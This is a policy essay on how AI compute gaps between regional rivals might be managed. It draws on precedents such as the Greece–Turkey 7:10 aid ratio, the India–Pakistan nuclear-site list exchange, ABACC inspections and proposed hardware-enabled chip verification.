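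The data centre, owned by the start-up Firebird, opened in the town of Hrazdan exactly a year after the summit. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026) puts its initial capacity at 15 MW and its planned size at 70,000 chips and 300 MW by the end of 2027. *WSJ* (2026), from the Armenian news agency ARKA, reports a plan for more than 100,000 chips and 400 MW by the same date. According to ServerNews, local users will get a fifth of the capacity and foreign companies the rest.

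The Armenian state has agreed to buy $25 million of computing from Firebird over five years. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $5 million a year would pay for about 230 chips running day and night. That is almost as many as South had in the earlier example, where it could run ten copies of a large open model. That much computing would be useful to an Armenian ministry but is unlikely to frighten Azerbaijan, which used Israeli and Turkish drones to win two wars.

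The chip offer therefore went to the weaker side and gave Armenia's government a benefit to point to from a peace that left Karabakh in Azerbaijani hands. There is no sign that the offer started an arms race. An analyst quoted in JAMnews' *US backs both Armenia and Azerbaijan* thinks American interest in both countries makes war less likely than interest in Armenia alone would.

The United States has not legally guaranteed the peace, since the memoranda create no rights or obligations. Its most solid commitment is a planned road and railway through Armenia, about 40 kilometres long, that will link mainland Azerbaijan to its exclave of Nakhchivan. A US–Armenian company will operate the route under a 99-year agreement. American staff and money on the border would make an attack there riskier.

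Chip licences give Washington leverage mainly over Armenia, although Azerbaijan is stronger and would be more likely to win a new war. To restrain Azerbaijan, the United States would have to withhold something it wants, such as arms or AI data centres. But Azerbaijan is also discussing an AI computing platform with CITIC, a Chinese state-owned group (Azernews, *Azerbaijan, China's CITIC Group discuss $1.5 billion-scale AI computing platform*, 2026). If that project goes ahead, an American offer of data centres will be worth less to Azerbaijan, which is the weakness Crawford identified in pivotal deterrence.

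### Holding a military ratio

The United States imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975 for invading Cyprus. Congress agreed to lift it in 1978, but supporters of Greece worried that renewed aid would upset the balance in the Aegean. Congress therefore began giving Greece about $7 of military aid for every $10 it gave Turkey. The law referred only to preserving the balance of military strength, and Congress applied the 7:10 ratio each year by custom. Presidents often asked for a larger share for Turkey, which had several times Greece's population and a border with the Soviet Union, but Congress usually restored the ratio.

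The United States gave Greece $7 in aid for every $10 it gave Turkey. An extra $100 million for Turkey therefore cost the United States $170 million, and both armies grew. The ratio covered only American aid, so either country could change the balance by spending its own money. Greece and Turkey did not go to war, but the ratio may have had little to do with that, since they were also NATO allies. In January 1996 they came close to fighting over two uninhabited islets, until American officials persuaded both to withdraw their forces. By then the United States was phasing out both the aid and the ratio.

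The United States aims to preserve Israel's military superiority rather than maintain a regional balance. A 2008 law defines Israel's "qualitative military edge" as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat from a state, a coalition of states or an armed group while sustaining minimal damage and casualties. Before a major arms sale to another Middle Eastern country, the administration must certify to Congress that the sale will not harm that edge.

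Such a rule may reassure Israel, but Israel's neighbours can expect it to keep them behind. It can also make one sale lead to another. In 2020 Israel dropped its objections to an American sale of F-35 fighters to the UAE after the Pentagon promised to strengthen Israel's forces. The UAE sale later stalled.

The legal definition of Israel's edge includes intelligence, surveillance and command systems, all of which AI can improve. But the certification applies to arms exports, and the Commerce Department licenses data-centre chips under separate rules for goods with civilian uses. The United States can therefore send 300,000 chips to Qatar, or let the Emirati armed forces buy them, without certifying anything about that edge.

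A 7:10 ratio in chips would be easy to calculate but could mean very little. If the side with fewer chips had chips four times as fast, it would have nearly three times as much compute as the other.

### Proving who attacked

An arbiter that wants to stop a war over a cyberattack may first have to show who was behind the attack. Neither India nor Pakistan has an official policy on publicly attributing such attacks, according to Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, and outsiders can't judge how good their evidence is. Pakistan's 2021 cybersecurity policy treats an attack on critical infrastructure as an act of aggression, so a mistaken attribution could be dangerous.

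Pytlak describes how Turla, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, broke into the network of SideCopy, a group linked to Pakistan, and used it to reach data stolen from the Indian military. An Indian investigator could easily have traced the operation to Pakistan and stopped there. Microsoft and the American telecoms company Lumen found that Turla was behind it. After malware turned up at India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant in 2019, some analysts suspected Pakistan, but security companies traced it to a North Korean group.

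AI can help a poorer state investigate an attack, since a model can search server logs much faster than a small team. But it can't supply a view of internet traffic around the world, which American intelligence agencies and a few large companies have and most regional powers lack.

If an attacker used a closed model, the model's developer may have better evidence than anyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. But a developer might be slower to publish if the attacker were a friendly government that Washington had approved as a customer. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have no record of the attack.

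Outside powers may also have to show that a message is false. During the Mumbai crisis in November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, eventually reached the real Mukherjee, who denied making the threat. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a similar hoax would no longer require a skilled impersonator.

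One technical remedy that Kempkey and colleagues mention is to attach a signed record of origin and edits to a photograph or video. The C2PA standard for such "content credentials" could help a ministry prove that a video is its own. But most genuine battlefield footage has no credentials, so their absence does not show that a video is fake, and a trusted outsider who can call both governments would still be useful.

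### Bias and moral hazard

A referee that supplies one side can put a lot of pressure on that side but perhaps very little on the other. In March 2025 the United States was trying to mediate between Ukraine and Russia while providing Ukraine with intelligence. After Trump quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president, Washington suspended that intelligence for about a week, along with access to some commercial satellite images. It restored them when Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire. Russia, which did not rely on American intelligence, did not accept the proposal. An AI supplier that cut off its client in a crisis would likewise have no leverage over the other side.

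In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that bias can make a mediator more believable, though the weaker side usually complains that a biased mediator cannot be fair. Suppose a mediator tells North that South will fight unless North gives up some territory. A mediator that cares only about peace would say this whether or not it was true, so North has little reason to believe it. A mediator that favours North would not want it to give up land needlessly, so its warning is more believable.

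Suppose a territorial concession by North would certainly prevent war, which the mediator counts as a loss of 10. If South is bluffing and the mediator says so, North will refuse to concede, leaving a 5% chance of accidental war and an expected loss of 0.5. The mediator will therefore tell the truth only if it counts North's loss of territory as worse than 0.5. If South is serious, a refusal brings a 60% chance of war and an expected loss of 6, so a mediator that counted North's loss of territory as worse than 6 would hide the danger. North can therefore trust a mediator that is moderately on its side, but not one that is neutral or fanatically on its side.

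In this example, large investments could make an AI supplier less believable, because they would give it a financial reason to say whatever kept the peace. If the supplier had so many data centres in the region that it would lose 30 in a war instead of 10, it would have to put a weight of more than 1.5 on North's loss before North could trust it.

If Kydd is right, rivals may need different referees. After a blackout in Delhi, India might believe an American finding that cleared Pakistan, unless it suspected that Washington would say anything to prevent a war. Pakistan would be more likely to accept that its own hackers were responsible if China said so. In a 2006 article, however, Kydd concluded that a mediator trying to build trust does better if it is fairly neutral. A biased ally may therefore be useful for giving a warning in a crisis but poorly suited to overseeing a long agreement.

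Expecting help can also encourage governments to take risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Yusuf thinks this partly explains Pakistan's decision to start the Kargil crisis and India's full mobilisation in 2001–02. Both governments wrongly expected the United States to support them. If American mediation cut the chance of a crisis becoming a major war from 10% to 4%, but made crises three times as common, the total risk of major war would rise by a fifth. Nobody knows the real numbers, and several of the crises began with terrorist attacks, which mediators don't control. Still, a supplier's promise to protect a client's data centres might make the client bolder towards its neighbours.

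### How regional wars draw in great powers

Sometimes the outside power joins the war. Yusuf expected that in a crisis between Israel and a nuclear-armed Iran, the United States would try to stop the fighting without completely alienating either side. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel attacked it in 2026, so the war does not refute his prediction. But it shows that fear of a regional nuclear power can lead an outsider to fight as well as to mediate.

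Kempkey and her co-authors set out two models of how a regional war could lead to a war between great powers. Model A follows one war step by step:

risk = *W* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

- *W* is how often regional wars break out.
- *I* is the chance that great powers back opposite sides.
- *E* is the chance that their involvement creates pressure for a direct clash.
- *D* is the chance that they manage to calm things down.

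They give no numbers for these. If a region had a 10% chance of war each year, *I* were 50%, *E* were 20% and *D* were 90%, the risk would be 0.1% a year. If *D* fell to 80%, the risk would double to 0.2%, even though crisis management would still succeed four times out of five.

Model B concerns the wider damage that regional wars do to relations between the great powers. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, then by a factor for the instability that regional wars add. If that factor were 1.2, the risk of a great-power war would be 20% higher than it would be without regional wars. Regional wars can add instability by leading a state to change patrons. Armenia, for example, turned towards the West after Russia failed to protect it, and nobody yet knows how far the United States would go to help Armenia. Fake videos could also make the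 great powers trust each other less, even when their own forces are far from the fighting.

The strongest evidence against Model A is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of regional wars but never fought each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to constant crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, for example, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Its early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

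Backing a proxy can also help a great power stay out of a war. Russia fought mainly through local forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous after it invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and her co-authors accept this point. They think AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk, because autonomous weapons might hit a patron's troops by mistake and leave less time for diplomacy. They also think the increase may be small.

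Even if dozens of regional wars have passed without leading to a superpower war, the risk from each could still be substantial. If there were 50 regional wars and each had a 5.8% chance of leading to a superpower war, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did. At that rate, 20 more regional wars would carry about a 70% chance of at least one superpower war. The true rate could also be close to zero.

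The record also depends on counting only the United States and the Soviet Union. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and many scholars count China as a major power from 1950. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots there, and both governments kept it quiet to avoid a wider war. India now relies heavily on the United States, and Pakistan on China. The United States and China have already fought each other in a regional war.

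## Ways to keep a gap from becoming a race

Rivals that don't trust an outside referee have other ways to keep an AI capability gap from starting an arms race. They or their suppliers can narrow the gap or try to make it less frightening. No regional rivals appear to have agreed to do either for military AI, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes and arms sales.

### Wider access to models

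If two neighbours can run nearly the same model, neither has to fear that a supplier will suddenly put the other ahead. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so they already provide some of this reassurance, but they don't narrow a gap in chips or engineers.

Anyone can download an open model, which is a serious drawback in South Asia, where attacks by gunmen have repeatedly set off crises. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned in October 2026 that armed groups were already using AI to plan and supply their operations, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). An open model that made India and Pakistan more equal could therefore also help militants start the next crisis between them. Equal access to a good hacking model might make both countries less secure if it helped attackers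 more than defenders.

A supplier could avoid some of these problems by giving both rivals a closed model on sealed chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this controlled deployment. Each government could use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the supplier could not take it back, which would prevent a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026. But suppliers have shown little willingness to give up the power to withdraw access, and nobody yet makes chips secure enough. Safeguards against writing cyberattacks would also not be enough on their own, because a model that could still search drone footage could help an army find its neighbour's missile launchers.

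### Pooling compute in the Gulf

The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, wants the six Gulf monarchies to join their data centres into one network. Each would first build as fast as it could at home, without waiting for a regional agreement, and they would later link their data centres and power grids. The institute thinks the Gulf could install 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, though this depends on American export approvals.

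Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman would probably gain most from sharing, because they could use their neighbours' chips instead of building huge sites. The savings may be smaller than they look, because the six countries' time zones are at most an hour apart and their banks and ministries are busy at the same time of day.

Shared infrastructure in the Gulf has kept running through a political dispute before. Throughout the blockade of 2017–21, Qatar kept sending gas through an undersea pipeline to the UAE, one of the countries blockading it. Stopping the flow would have hurt both countries. But a compute pool needs more trust than a pipeline, because the host of a data centre might be able to read what its partners are computing.

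Pooling among the monarchies would widen their lead over Iran. Enemies occasionally share expensive machines. Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are all members of SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for experiments. But they use it for open science that none of them minds the others seeing. It is hard to imagine Israel or Iran running its targeting software on a machine the other could access. American sanctions have also made it difficult for Iran to pay its share of SESAME's costs, and joint membership did not keep Israel and Iran from war.

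### Restraint by suppliers

The United States and China could agree not to sell a country AI that its neighbouring rival could not match. Arms suppliers have tried similar agreements. The Tripartite Declaration of 1950 failed once Egypt found another seller. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed to avoid arms sales that would destabilise a region, and began telling one another about sales to the Middle East. China pulled out the next year because of a dispute outside that region, over the United States' decision to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

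The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, and its members later agreed to refuse most nuclear trade with countries that did not accept full international inspection. This kept most foreign reactors out of both India and Pakistan for years. In 2008, at American urging, the group made an exception for India. China then agreed to build two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older deal covered them.

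Whether restraint is profitable depends a good deal on how quickly each supplier can catch the other cheating. Suppose two suppliers each earn 4 a year from a region while both keep an agreement to limit sales. If one secretly breaks it, that supplier earns 10 a year until its rival notices, after which both sell freely and earn 2 a year each. If *d* is the value today of 1 earned next year, and the rival takes *k* years to notice, keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if *d*ᵏ is at least 0.75.

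| Years before the rival notices | How much a supplier must value next year's income, compared with this year's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 91% |

Large chip shipments are much easier to notice than rented compute or early access to a model, so suppliers could keep an agreement on shipments more easily than one on models.

The United States could limit sales of the most advanced chips on its own for now, because China can't yet supply a substitute in large numbers. The Middle East Institute puts Huawei two to three years behind, but argues that Washington should use the time to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem". A supplier that expects to lose its lead has a strong reason to sell quickly. A September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to alert each other to AI problems that threaten national security shows at least some interest in cooperation, but giving up customers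 would be a much larger commitment.

### Promises between rivals

Rivals can also make a gap less dangerous through confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and promises not to attack certain sites. One such promise, between India and Pakistan, has lasted unusually long. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites, with coordinates, every 1 January since 1992, including in 2002, while their armies faced each other, and in 2026, less than eight months after their last conflict.

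The agreement has no inspectors. Each side decides what to list, and each reportedly left an enrichment site off its first list. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, but the danger of radiation drifting over the border may be a bigger reason for this than the agreement.

An AI version might list the data centres that run hospitals, banks and power grids. It would probably be weaker, because attackers have less reason to hold back when destroying a site releases no radiation. A government could also move military work into a listed site soon after exchanging lists. The promise would be more believable if both sides kept their military computing elsewhere, as Emirati officials have considered doing.

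A promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems would be harder to check but might be more valuable. If Pakistan's commanders lost contact with their launchers during a crisis, they could mistake a spying operation or a software fault for the start of an attack. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Israel voted against, but India and Pakistan did not. Keeping humans in control would not stop states from hacking a rival's systems, however, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

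Hotlines and advance notice have a mixed record between India and Pakistan. The two armies used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. But in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. By Pakistan's account, India did not use the hotline to warn it. India admitted the mistake two days later. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles. An agreement on autonomous drones would need wording broad enough to cover the next type of weapon too.

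The UN keeps a directory of official contacts in each country for cyberattacks. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAMIB, reports that Russia wants to improve it. A directory could help an Indian official reach the right person in Islamabad after a blackout, but the official would still have to decide whether to believe that person's answer.

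### Summits and UN talks on military AI

Wider talks have not produced binding rules. The main series of summits is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Around 60 had endorsed the results of the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. One of the 20 principles is to share information about national oversight of military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a state could cite national security and share nothing.

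More countries joined later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, but not the United States or China.

| Regional rivals | Endorsed the 2026 declaration |
|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Pakistan only |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | Armenia only |
| Algeria and Morocco | Morocco only |
| Greece and Turkey | Both |
| Israel, Iran and the Gulf monarchies | None |

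In all three split pairs, the state with the smaller military budget endorsed the declaration. Three pairs are too few to prove anything, but a weaker state has more to gain from rules that would also restrain its neighbour.

The UN process has broader support. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal talks on military AI. Israel, Russia, North Korea, Burundi and the United States voted against. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but objected that this one could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, and Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the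 Geneva security institute GCSP, suggests the talks could grow into a single forum for the subject, but expects trouble from the great powers.

On 30 October a General Assembly committee approved further talks for 2027 and 2028. States have yet to agree on what any of these processes should produce (SIPRI, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, 2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a plan to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. These talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a result (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Two neighbours that wanted limits on each other's drones could probably agree sooner by themselves.

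### Inspecting each other

Argentina and Brazil both secretly developed uranium enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s, but neither built a bomb. After civilian governments returned, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries founded a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks both.

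ABACC shows that neighbours can inspect each other without revealing every secret. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let it check the plant without fully seeing the centrifuges. But ABACC is weaker evidence that inspection can make enemies trust each other, because Argentina and Brazil had settled a long quarrel over river dams in 1979 and their presidents were already on good terms. Israel and Iran would start from a far worse position.

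Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they can weigh what they are looking for. They calculate

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 104 kg, 1 kg is missing and inspectors ask where it went. They can't detect the copying of an AI model this way, because the original stays in place.

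| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Easy for anyone with access to the files |
| Amount that matters | The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium | No agreed figure; about 24 H100s can run a very large open model |
| Location | Mostly a limited number of special sites | Possibly a rented data centre abroad |
| Signs of military use | High enrichment or missing material | Often none outside the software |
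| How long a clean inspection stays useful | Weeks or months | Perhaps a few hours |

Hardware checks would rely on an extra processor that Aarne and Petrie propose adding to each AI chip. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, the processor sits with the chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors what goes in and out. It could sign a statement that a model's training had used less than a given amount of compute, or that the chip was near a known landmark, without revealing anything else. Opening the case would erase the secret key used for signing, so the chip could no longer produce valid statements.

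India would be unlikely to trust such a processor from China, and Pakistan might not trust an American one. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors, one from each bloc, in the same case and locking the chip if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could then trust the pair unless the two blocs were working together against it. This would suit India and Pakistan, since neither makes advanced AI chips, but the United States and China would have to cooperate first.

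Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That may be reasonable protection against a secret project on a superpower's scale. But if the cheat needed only 24 chips to run an open model, the chance would fall to about 2%. For a 50% chance, inspectors would have to test about one chip in 35, and some of the tests destroy the chip or take a long time. Hardware checks could also miss ordinary chips that a government had bought earlier or smuggled in. The method therefore works better against enormous training runs, which hardly any regional power can afford, than against the small clusters that its neighbour might be worried about.

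Weapons are harder still to check. A drone's chip could prove in peacetime that a human had to approve each attack, but the owner might replace it with an unrestricted chip as soon as war began. Aarne and Petrie treat this as an open problem. They also mention a simpler option, an agreement not to build up huge drone fleets, which inspectors could check without special chips. For two neighbours this looks more practical than counting compute. It would not cover hacking, though, and a country with many delivery drones might be able to arm them.

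### Hedging between suppliers

All of these measures depend on a neighbour or a supplier keeping its word. A state that buys from several suppliers relies less on either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India keep their options open by delaying commitments and siding with each superpower only on some issues. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries that each supply something the others need.

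The history of arms sales supports this view. India's several suppliers served it better in 1965 than Pakistan's dependence on the United States did. Hedging also doesn't require a government to trust its worst enemy.

Buying from more than one supplier mainly protects a country against the suppliers themselves. If each of two suppliers had an independent 10% chance of cutting the country off in a given year, the chance of losing both would be only 1%, but the chance of losing at least one would rise to 19%. A country that needs both to keep its systems running would therefore be worse off than with one. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that states can become dependent on suppliers when they buy military AI, and recommends that before signing a contract they settle questions such as who can audit the system. Suppliers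 may also punish a country for buying from others, as Washington did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme.

Hedging among several suppliers does little to calm a neighbour and may alarm it more. Pakistan sees each of India's arms suppliers as another source of danger. Hedging also makes it harder to get suppliers to show restraint, since each can say that another would have made the sale anyway.

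Hedging is probably the better protection against losing access to AI, but an agreement with the neighbour is better protection against a misread crisis. A government can usually do both. India has given Pakistan a list of its nuclear sites every January for more than thirty years and has not lost a supplier by doing so.
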